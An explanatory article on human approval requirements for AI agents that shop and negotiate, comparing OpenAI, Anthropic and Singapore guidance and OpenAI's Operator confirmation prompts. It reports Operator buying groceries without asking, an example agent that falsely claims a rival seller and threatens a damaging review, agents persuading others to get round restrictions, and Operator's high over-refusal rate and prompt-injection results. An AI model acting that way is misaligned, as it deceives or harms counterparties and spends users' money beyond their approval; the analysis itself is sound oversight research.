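# Human approval before AI agents buy or negotiate for their users

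## What an approval requirement is, and the steps of a negotiation

An approval requirement is a rule that an AI agent may not take a certain action until a person has agreed to it. Such rules now matter in practice because agents can search shops, write to sellers, haggle and pay for their users. Agent developers, payment firms and lawmakers have all written rules about when the user must agree first. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user for approval before the final step of an order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy or pay.

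A purchase often follows a negotiation, though, in which either side may make offers, concessions, claims about rival sellers, or even threats. These can settle the price or do harm well before payment. It therefore matters whether an approval requirement covers only the purchase or also what the agent writes to the other side beforehand.

### The agent and the parties

No sharp line separates an agent from other AI software. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls a system more agentic the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". That covers how hard the goal is, how complicated the environment is, how well the system copes with surprises, and how far it gets without human help. A chatbot that only drafts a message to a seller scores low on the last of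 these, while a system that sends the message, reads the reply and answers it scores higher. In practice, most agents consist of a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card.

The white paper also distinguishes three roles. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds the product around the model by writing its standing instructions, connecting its tools and designing the screen the user sees. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can hold two of these roles, and two companies can share one. All three parties can limit the agent in different ways. A developer can train the model to ask before it pays, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. A deployer can build the payment tool so that no payment goes through until the user clicks to approve it. The user can set a budget.

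The counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of the deal, whom Shavit and colleagues include among "third parties". An approval requirement has the user approve the action and gives the counterparty no say, even when the action is a message that would harm only the seller.

### Three ways to keep a person in charge

The user can decide on each action just before it happens, set limits beforehand, or read a record afterwards. These methods differ mainly in when the checking happens. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, watching an agent less does not remove the work of checking it, because someone still has to settle the agent's authority in advance and someone has to validate and repair the result. People also combine these methods. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers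 and found that they set controls in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed what it had done.

A confirmation prompt is a yes-or-no question shown to the user just before a particular action, which waits for the answer. Of the categories of agent safeguards in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this is the only one in which the agent pauses for a human decision. Each prompt takes little time to answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse twelve requests each from an agent that handled email, documents or procurement. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start. With an ordinary prompt, which described only the next action, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, and participants approved 66 of the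 120 forbidden requests (55%). Another group also saw the original restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. They took 38.6 seconds and still approved 39 of 120 (32.5%).

In many of these cases, the problem arose in the steps before the approval request. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and nothing on the screen shows that the file contains the raw rows. The study had 20 unpaid volunteers per group and no preregistered analysis, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The mix of requests also differed from ordinary life, where forbidden requests are presumably rare and people have less reason to stay alert.

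Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse a rare dangerous request in programming. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The result probably overstates how careless people are with things they own, because the testers had no project of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its own alternative to prompts. Still, Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of the prompts in its coding agent, most of them presumably harmless.

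The usual name for this is approval fatigue. Perplexity and Anthropic both called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Users may not notice that they have stopped checking, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people. Others knowingly switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had allowed everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so even a careful reader could not have judged it.

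Anthropic's alternative is an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and became the default in its coding agent in August 2026. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The check takes the person out of most decisions, so it is not a way of keeping a person in charge.

Advance authorization is approval the user gives beforehand for any action within stated limits, such as buying any used bicycle in good condition for up to $400. When it reaches those limits, the agent may stop or ask the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how builders equip agents, calls the second option an escalation trigger and lists irreversible operations, sensitive data and low confidence as typical reasons to use it.

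Here the user spends time at the start, and again whenever the agent needs to do something new. For that reason, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox, a closed-off workspace with preset permissions, safe but high-maintenance. People under time pressure set loose limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let certain system commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share that allowed any command outright at 5%, with another 43% whose rules had much the same effect. These figures do not measure how often harm followed.

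Loosely worded permission can also be interpreted too broadly. Anthropic's engineers ran their automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses they examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For instance, it took a request to "clean up" a piece of work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Telling an agent to "get me a good price" is at least as open to interpretation.

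Some evidence nevertheless favours asking early. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based arrangements, but participants were not as much better at stepping in once a problematic action was on the screen. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see, against 3% of single permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been merely unhelpful, but people evidently read them.

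A log reviewed afterwards lets the agent act freely and gives the user a record of what it did. Shavit and colleagues recommend such a log as a lighter measure than approval. They say it can cover more actions without slowing the agent much, but that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Reading the log takes minutes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm read the logs of finished web tasks and judged whether each result was correct. With the standard log, they took 233 seconds per task on average and judged 73% correctly. With a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they took 221 seconds and judged 77% correctly.

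Half the results were wrong, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display. They were more confident when they made this mistake with the redesigned display. Twelve people are too few to establish an error rate, but an earlier round of the same research shows how such a mistake can happen. A participant had the agent add side dishes to a pizza order and believed the log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two.

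Checking late also means redoing work. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *n* steps right in a row with probability *pⁿ*. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) simulated a shopping agent with *p* = 0.875 and *n* = 8, values based on trial runs with the agents of the time, which gives about a 34% chance of getting every step right. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but their chance of an error-free run still falls as tasks get longer. Across shopping, image editing and a cooking game, the study's 48 participants needed 264.7 seconds per task, including the agent's working time, when they checked only at the end. They needed 228.9 seconds with a few checks along the way, at points a model had chosen to minimize expected time. The savings came from tasks where the error occurred early; when it occurred late, the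 extra checks took slightly more time than they saved.

In that model, the harm from a mistake is measured by the seconds it takes to find it, correct it and redo the step. That measure is reasonable for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not for a message to a seller, because the seller has already read it by the time the user opens the log.

### The steps of a negotiation

Buying at a fixed price takes one decision, while bargaining takes several. An offer is a proposal of terms that become a deal if the other side agrees to them, and that agreement is called acceptance. A bargaining move is any step that can change the terms before acceptance: an offer, a concession, a claim, a promise or a threat. Each side also has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still rather make a deal than walk away. This is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would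 take.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular used bicycle. The seller asks $450 but would accept $340, which the seller does not reveal. The user will pay at most $400. Any price between $340 and $400 leaves both better off than no deal. At a price *p*, the user gains 400 − *p* dollars and the seller gains *p* − 340. These gains always total $60, so within that range each dollar off the price goes from the seller to the user. At $380, the user gains $20 and the seller gains $40.

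Neither side knows the other's reservation price, and much of bargaining is trying to change what the other side believes about one's own. A walk-away claim is a statement that one will buy or sell elsewhere. It may be a lie, but if it is true, it is useful information for the other side. A threat here means a statement that the speaker will harm the other side unless it does as asked. A buyer who posts a damaging review leaves the seller worse off than before they met, while a buyer who goes elsewhere does not.

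The agent then does seven things.

| Act | What the agent does | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the bicycle's condition | A question, which proposes no terms |
| 2 | Offers $320 | An offer below the seller's reservation price |
| 3 | Raises the offer to $360 | A concession, and a new offer |
| 4 | Claims, falsely, to have another seller | A false walk-away claim |
| 5 | Threatens a damaging review unless the price falls | A threat |
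| 6 | Accepts at $380 | Acceptance |
| 7 | Pays | Payment |

Making an offer gives the other side the power to close the deal, so act 3 can lead to an agreement on price without the agent ever reaching act 6. The seller would take $340, and so could accept $360 immediately.

Ratification is the user's acceptance or rejection of a deal that the agent has provisionally reached. Trade union negotiators, for example, often bring back a contract for the members to vote on. For the bicycle, ratification would fall between acts 6 and 7, and the agent would have to tell the seller that its acceptance of $380 was provisional. A confirmation prompt at act 7 can appear on the user's screen at nearly the same moment, but there the user decides whether to pay for a deal that the seller may already regard as closed.

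A user could insist on approving all seven acts. This would take just under two minutes at the 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for a bare prompt, and four and a half minutes at 38.6 seconds, with the log open. That is not much time for a $380 bicycle, but the prompts would arrive one at a time, whenever the seller replied.

The test for every rule from here on is which of the seven acts it stops. A rule stops an act if it forbids the act or makes the agent wait for the user's approval. It allows an act if the agent can go ahead within limits the user approved beforehand. Logging an act does not stop it, because the act has already happened by then.

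## OpenAI's 2023 white paper and later guidance for developers

In December 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, including requiring a person's approval before important actions. They wrote that systems of the time, such as GPT-4, could complete only "a limited range of real-world tasks", and they listed many open questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government of Singapore have since published guidance that answers some of those questions.

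The white paper opens with a hypothetical accident. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have prevented this. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have blocked every action that lacked the user's explicit approval. The user could have withheld the power to make purchases from the agent, and the airline could have refused to sell the ticket without a human's affirmative consent.

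The deployer's rule would cover everything the agent does within that one product. The airline's rule would apply to any agent buying its tickets, including one whose deployer never asks the user anything. Shavit and colleagues worry that, with so many possible safeguards, each party can blame the others. They want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that goes uncompensated.

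The ticket has a fixed price and the agent buys it in one step, so asking the user just before the purchase would have prevented the whole loss. If an agent negotiates before it buys, asking only then would not prevent all of it.

### When to ask, and what to forbid

The white paper argues that some decisions are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance that the agent gets them wrong. Its example of an action that needs prior authorization is an "irreversible large financial transaction". Suppose an agent buys the wrong thing once in a hundred purchases and the user can't get the money back. The average loss per purchase is $3.80 for a $380 bicycle and $380 for a $38,000 car, but answering an approval prompt takes the user about the same time for either. A right to a refund reduces both losses.

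Shavit and colleagues also link the need for approval to the difficulty of predicting how agents will behave. While testing remains immature, they write, deployers and users may have to rely more on human approval. They leave open how much to relax the requirement once a model has proved reliable at a particular task.

The white paper describes two difficulties with approval. The user needs enough context to understand what the action will lead to, and a user who faces many requests has to answer each one quickly. Later experiments confirm that the second difficulty is a real problem. One remedy the paper mentions is a minimum review time, to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". More time would not supply missing context, however. For example, the prompt "Pay $380 to this seller?" describes the payment correctly but omits that the agent got the price by inventing a rival seller and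 threatening to leave a bad review.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" would forbid some actions outright, such as controlling weapons. It also says that agents may need to refuse when a user intends harm. That might stop the threat in the bicycle example if the user had asked for it, but the user only wanted a bicycle, and the agent came up with the threat by itself.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also proposes time-outs, in which the agent stops at intervals until a person has reviewed its work and reauthorized it. They are meant to keep agents from running unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. A daily time-out would interrupt a week-long negotiation, but if the seller replies immediately, the agent could complete all seven acts in ten minutes, before any time-out.

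The white paper recommends a log, which it calls a ledger, as a lighter alternative to approval. Ideally, the ledger would include the agent's reasoning, though the paper warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision. The paper also suggests showing the user what other agents wrote to the user's agent, since those messages could reveal an attempt to manipulate it. In the bicycle example, the ledger could show that the agent had no other seller, but only after the real seller had lowered the price.

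Stopping the agent halfway creates a similar difficulty. The white paper gives the example of an agent that is shut down after sending two of five invitations to a meeting. It suggests that the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as an automatic note telling the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. A bargaining agent would also need a fallback. If the user cuts off its access to money just after it has offered $360, the seller may still accept, so a message withdrawing the offer would have to go out at the same moment.

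### Persuasion and contracts in the white paper

The white paper comes closest to discussing bargaining when it describes a way around restrictions. An agent that may not take some action could email a person and convince them to take it instead, while hiding the likely consequences from the user. A rule that blocks only the final action wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to send the email. In the bicycle example, an agent that cannot pay without approval might persuade the seller to hand over the bicycle now and bill the user later. The user would then owe the money even though the agent never used the payment tool.

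Shavit and colleagues propose confining the agent to monitored channels. This is a reasonable safeguard against an agent trying to escape its limits, but it helps less with a negotiating agent, whose ordinary work is to write persuasive messages. A monitor would have to distinguish an honest argument for a lower price from a false one, and the white paper gives no advice on how to do this.

The white paper leaves open whether the user's approval should always be required for some interactions, "such as formation of legal contracts". If the user had to approve every contract, the agent would need approval before making any offer the seller could accept, because the seller can close the deal by accepting, as with the agent's $360 offer. Under such a rule, the agent would not need approval for the question about the bicycle's condition, the false claim or the threat, because none of them lets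 the seller conclude a deal by saying yes.

The white paper never mentions negotiation or bargaining. It uses "offer" only for what it offers readers, such as an initial set of practices, and "threat" only in "life-threatening" and the titles of cited works. It does consider people whom an agent might harm, including the victim of a criminal who uses one for a scam. As a remedy, it proposes an identifier that traces the agent to its user, which the other side could demand before a financial transaction. A seller threatened by an agent could use the identifier to learn whom to complain about, but only after receiving the threat.

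### Later guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025), written for software teams, lists "Send emails and texts" among the actions an agent can take. *From AI Chatbots to AI Agents* (2025), a summary by the outside firm DevContentOps, gives "issuing refunds or making payments" as examples of high-risk decisions that call for human approval. According to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, the guide also recommends human intervention when an agent repeatedly fails at its task.

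OpenAI also supplies software that lets a deployer make the agent pause before it uses a particular tool. The documentation for this feature, *Guardrails and human review*, gives the example of cancelling a customer's order. The model can decide to cancel the order, but the agent waits until a person approves or rejects the step.

Which of a bargaining agent's acts are stopped depends on the tool the deployer marks. Marking the payment tool stops only act 7, while marking the messaging tool stops acts 1 to 6, since a harmless question and a threat are both sent as messages. A deployer who wants to stop the threat but allow the question needs a way to judge each message's content.

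The model itself could make this judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a statement of how the company wants its models to behave, tells the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This guidance fits the false claim better than any rule about payments, because an agent should not assume that a user would lie to save $20. But the protection depends on the model recognizing that it has made an assumption. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also expects agents to settle many details without help "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

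In August 2025, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* set a broader condition for human approval. It says humans should keep control of how an agent pursues their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". In its example, an agent finds that a company is overspending on software, and the company would probably want to give approval before the agent cancels subscriptions or switches to cheaper plans. The framework doesn't mention contracts or negotiation, although cancelling a subscription usually ends a contract.

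Two other examples in the same framework involve dealings with other people. An agent that helps plan a wedding researches venues, compares their prices and draws up a budget, but Anthropic does not describe it writing to a venue or asking for a discount. In the other example, an agent told to reduce customer churn starts contacting the company's facilities team about noise in the office. Anthropic proposes that the agent clearly explain to the puzzled user why it did this, but not that it ask before sending the message.

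Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026, describes settings that give users more control over messages. Users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For instance, they might let the agent read their calendar freely but require it to ask before sending invitations. These settings apply the framework's general principle and let the user decide whether messages count as high-stakes.

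For tasks with dozens of steps, Anthropic recommends letting users approve a whole plan at once, as they can with its coding agent. A plan for the bicycle might be to open at $320, go no higher than $380 and then pay. The user would see the whole strategy, which individual prompts never show. But the plan cannot include the seller's replies, and the agent may have no reason to invent a rival seller until the seller has refused $360. Anthropic acknowledges that agents often meet situations their plans did not cover, and it trains its models to pause in ambiguous ones. Its agent checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is evidence that the model responds to difficulty, but it does not show whether the model would pause before lying.

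### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the first version of its guidance on AI agents on 22 January 2026. The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the current edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), for organisations that deploy agents.

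IMDA suggests four kinds of occasion for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, including "actions that may trigger liability"
- irreversible actions, for which it gives the examples "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments"
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal
- limits set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

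IMDA explicitly names communications. It mentions contracts elsewhere, in its advice on assessing risk, where it gives "entering into a contract or sale" as a step that may be hard to undo because it creates obligations. An organisation that followed both passages would have its agent ask before agreeing to a sale. This comes closer than any of the other texts to answering the white paper's question about contracts, though IMDA does not say that approval is always necessary. It does not discuss negotiation. It warns that competing firms' pricing agents might watch one another and settle on higher prices, but it treats this as a risk of agents interacting and proposes no approval rule for it.

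One of IMDA's case studies gives a good reason to check an agent's messages. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had been told as required information. A bargaining agent that did the same could tell the seller that the user will pay up to $400. The seller would then have little reason to accept less, and the user could lose the whole gain from the deal even if the agent never lied to or threatened anyone.

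IMDA also addresses the risk, raised in the white paper, that people will approve requests without properly reviewing them. It says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For complex decisions, editing the agent's proposal may work better than accepting or rejecting it. A user could, for example, change a $360 offer to $340 before it is sent. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification. IMDA also suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they overrule the agent. Few refusals may mean that nobody is reading the requests or that the agent is making good ones, so someone also has to check a sample of the decisions.

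IMDA suggests that the agent should not act if nobody is available to approve. In the bicycle example, a seller who replies at midnight gets no answer until the user wakes up, and may sell to someone else.

IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "sending communications". Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses a more selective method, scoring each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to act on 30%, and may not handle the remaining 10%. Under this method, a question about the bicycle would score very differently from a threat to the seller, even though the agent cannot take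 back either message.

### The bicycle purchase under this guidance

The table applies the three main sets of guidance to the seven acts, taking IMDA's suggested examples literally.

| Act | Shavit and colleagues | Anthropic | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about condition | Does not stop it | User's setting for messages | Stops it |
| 2 and 3. Offers of $320 and $360 | Open question, since a contract could follow | User's setting for messages | Stops them |
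| 4. False claim of another seller | Does not stop it | User's setting for messages | Stops it |
| 5. Threat of a damaging review | Stops it only if the agent refuses to carry out harm the user intends | User's setting for messages | Stops it |
| 6. Acceptance at $380 | Open question | User's setting for messages | Stops it |
| 7. Payment | Stops it if the sum is large and the payment irreversible | Stops it if high-stakes or if the user has chosen approval | Stops it |

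The organisation deploying the agent chooses its own checkpoints, so IMDA's column may be less strict in practice than it looks. The organisation could decide that only formal correspondence counts as "sending communications" and let the agent chat with sellers freely. It could also rely on the user's spending limit. If approval were required only above $500, the agent could make the false claim, threaten the seller and pay $380 without asking for approval.

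IMDA advises organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an agent, what it has authority to decide and which human to contact. A customer negotiating with a shop's sales agent could therefore learn whether the agent's agreement binds the shop. IMDA doesn't give the same advice for a private buyer's agent, so the bicycle's owner could receive the threat without knowing whether a person had approved it or was involved at all.

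## OpenAI's Operator: asking before the final step

On 23 January 2025, thirteen months after the white paper, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could spend its users' money. It was a research preview for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Operator worked from screenshots of web pages and used a cursor and keyboard to fill in forms, order groceries or book a table.

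Operator was probably the first agent of its kind whose approval requirement became widely documented. OpenAI published test results for the confirmation prompts, and within three days an outside researcher had obtained the model's written instructions. Operator was not the first such agent, though. In *Introducing Operator*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted how much it looked like a demonstration that Anthropic had released the previous October.

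In July 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into a successor called ChatGPT agent, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). The company has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to newer tools, including a cloud browser that still pauses for confirmation.

### Confirm, supervise or refuse

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released at launch, explains how the company decided when the agent should ask for approval. OpenAI separates the user's task, such as buying shoes, from the actions needed to complete it, such as searching for shoes, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. It rated tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others, and by how easily someone could undo that harm. Buying the wrong shoes would inconvenience and annoy the user, so the policy requires a safeguard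 before the purchase.

OpenAI used three main treatments for risky tasks and actions.

| Treatment | When it applies | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent is about to do something that affects the outside world | The agent waits for the user's yes or no | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Watch mode | The agent is on a sensitive website | The agent pauses whenever the user stops watching | Email and financial services |
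| Refusal | OpenAI considers the task too risky | The agent declines | Trading stocks, banking transactions, deciding on a job application |

More than one of these can apply to the same task. If the agent emails a bicycle seller through Gmail, the user has to keep watching the page and approve each email before it goes out.

Watch mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. OpenAI then shows a warning that lets the user keep the task paused or go back to monitoring it. Watch mode stops none of the seven acts, because it requires the user to be present, not to agree. It is useful as a backup, since a user who is watching may still take control before the model clicks "send" if it fails to ask.

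OpenAI also trained Operator to have the user take over the browser to enter any password or payment details a site required. This gave the user another chance to stop a purchase, unless the shop already had their card on file.

None of the treatments depended on price. Shavit and colleagues had written about large, irreversible transactions, but Operator was supposed to ask before every purchase, however small.

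### The written rule

The model also had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the user's request. OpenAI did not release it, but *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) includes extracts from a copy obtained by the researcher Johann Rehberger. In them, OpenAI instructs the model to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects". The examples include submitting purchases, deleting things, making appointments and sending a message. The model should not ask before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps.

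Asking before the final step works well for an ordinary online shop. Filling a cart doesn't commit the user to anything, and the item, price and delivery address are all settled by the time the agent reaches the last button, so one prompt there covers the whole purchase.

However, the rule depends on the model recognizing which click completes the action. The tools in Operator's system prompt are mouse and keyboard commands such as click, scroll and type, with no separate tool for paying or sending a message. A deployer can make some agents wait for approval before they use a payment tool, but doing the same with Operator would mean making it wait before every click. OpenAI instead trained and instructed the model to distinguish a click that places an order from other clicks, such as one that opens a photograph.

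### How often Operator asked

OpenAI first ran the model without any safeguards on 100 prompts of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

- an email sent to the wrong person
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from a large number of emails
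- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

With a sample of only 100, the true error rate for such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Only one of the five serious errors was a purchase, so a rule that covered payments alone would have missed the other four.

OpenAI then tested the model with its safeguards on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. It reported an average recall of 92%. Recall is the share of the cases requiring a prompt in which the agent actually gave one:

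recall = needed prompts given / (needed prompts given + needed prompts missed)

If every task counted equally, the model failed to ask in about 49 of the 607.

If the same 92% rate held for purchases, and each purchase were independent, the chance that the agent would ask every time over *n* purchases would be 0.92ⁿ. That is 66% for five purchases, 43% for ten and 19% for twenty. A user who bought two things a week would more likely than not have at least one unapproved purchase by the end of the fifth week.

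Most purchases the model makes without asking would still have been what the user wanted. If the model makes a mistake in 13% of tasks and fails to ask in 8%, and the two are unrelated, both happen in about 1% of tasks. They may well be related, though, since a model that has misunderstood the request may also be wrong about whether it needs to ask.

OpenAI claimed that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but it didn't explain the calculation. A recall of 92% would give roughly that figure if users caught every mistake they were shown. If they caught only 45%, like the people shown an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the reduction would be about 41%. That estimate is probably too low, because a wrong item in a food order is easier to spot than invoice data hidden inside a file. The real reduction was probably between 41% and 90%.

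The 92% also doesn't measure how often Operator asked for confirmation unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100% but be useless. OpenAI measured false alarms for other safeguards. On a standard set of ChatGPT requests, Operator wrongly refused 45% of the harmless ones, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. A separate monitor that looked for malicious instructions on web pages flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. There is no comparable number for confirmations, although needless prompts add to approval fatigue. An early article in Sherwood News predicted that "babysitting" the agent would take users longer than doing the task themselves.

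OpenAI reported that Operator refused 94% of artificially generated examples of tasks it should refuse outright, such as banking transactions. OpenAI intended its safeguards to overlap, so a bank transfer that Operator failed to refuse could still have triggered a confirmation prompt or watch mode.

### An unapproved grocery purchase

Two weeks after the launch, Operator bought groceries its user had not asked it to buy. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

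Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to the delivery service Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Without asking for permission, Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid another $18.24 for delivery, service, priority handling, a bag and a tip, for a total of $31.43.

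OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised to tighten confirmation requirements and to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

A single journalist's purchase can't establish how often this happened, but OpenAI's word "occasionally" is consistent with a model that failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases where it should have. The case also shows how the other safeguards could fail at the same time. Because Fowler's card was on file, Operator didn't need to hand him control to enter payment details. It kept working after he walked away, so watch mode was apparently not active on Instacart.

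A prompt would have prevented this purchase because Fowler did not want to buy anything, but it might not have helped someone who did want eggs. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees, according to Fowler. If a prompt had shown the same number, the user could have approved $19.68 and paid $31.43. Fowler caught a similar error when Operator looked for a cheaper internet plan and reported that one cost $13 a month, when $13 was the amount he would save each month compared with his current plan.

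In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and repeated the confirmation test. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that recall had risen to 94% and that the agent now asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI did not say how many transactions there were, but the 20 categories averaged about 30 tasks each, and after a perfect score on 30 tasks the true miss rate could still be as high as nearly 10%.

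If Operator asked before every financial transaction, all the prompts it missed must have been for other kinds of action. OpenAI didn't break these down, so it's unclear whether they included sending messages, which would matter a good deal to a user whose agent negotiates.

The scores are uncertain by a point or two. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) later listed the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, and warned that the test had underestimated how often their successor asked for approval.

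### What the rule means for bargaining

Operator's instructions require it to ask the user before sending a message. In the bicycle example, the agent would therefore need approval before offering the seller $320, just as it would before asking about the bicycle's condition. The offer requires approval because it is a message, not because the seller could close the deal by accepting it.

Taken literally, the rule requires Operator to ask before all seven acts, since the first six are messages and the last is a purchase. This covers much more than asking only at payment, and it lets the user see each message before it is sent. In one of the system card's examples, Operator drafts an email requesting a password reset, leaves the draft open on the screen and asks whether to send it. A bicycle buyer who read the draft of act 5 would see the threat before it was sent.

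Reading the draft message in act 4 would help the user less. The agent might write that another seller is asking $340. The user may be pleased to hear this, but cannot tell from the message whether the agent found that seller or made it up.

The words "final step" can also be read more narrowly. If the task is to buy the bicycle, the final step is the payment, and the messages to the seller come earlier. The model could then send them without asking, as it might add items to a cart. The system card supports the broader reading, because it lists sending an email beside completing a purchase as something to confirm. But in its example, sending one email is the whole task. OpenAI reported no test in which the agent had to exchange several messages with someone before a purchase, so the 92% is weak evidence of what Operator would have done in a negotiation.

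Buyers can make some offers without sending a message, by entering a price in a box on many marketplaces or clicking a bid button on auction sites. These offers affect the seller as much as emailed ones, so the general wording about external side effects ought to cover them. But the examples in the instructions do not mention offers or bids, so the model would have to infer that the wording applies.

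Requiring approval for each message is a practical problem in live chat, because the user would have to approve every line. Fowler reported that Operator failed to negotiate with a live customer service agent, but he did not say what went wrong.

Operator also had to check with the user before following instructions from an email or a website. This rule could protect the user from the seller, though OpenAI wrote it to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a page to take control of an agent. OpenAI tested the model on 31 scenarios chosen because they had worked on older versions. The model without safeguards followed the planted instructions 62% of the time, and the final model did so 23% of the time. An honest seller also gives instructions, such as "send a $50 deposit tonight and I'll hold it for you". Read literally, the rule would require the agent to ask the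 user before sending the deposit, even if it had already decided that doing so was a good idea.

OpenAI dealt with lies and threats mainly through its rules for users, which forbid using Operator to deceive others on purpose, to cause financial loss through deception or manipulation, or to bully or harass people. A user who told the agent to invent a rival seller would break these rules. OpenAI's published refusal tests for Operator also concern harmful requests from users, and they do not measure how often the agent lies without being told to.

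OpenAI also did not test how persuasive Operator was. It carried over the "medium" persuasion risk rating it had given GPT-4o and ran new risk tests only for biological threats and for the agent's ability to operate and acquire resources independently. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as a chatbot, without a browser it could use to write to sellers.

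## Browser and computer-use agents in 2026

Since Operator, the makers of browser agents have written longer lists of what an agent must ask the user about. They disagree most about payment. In 2026, an agent told to buy something may ask first, hand the checkout to the user or refuse, depending on the company.

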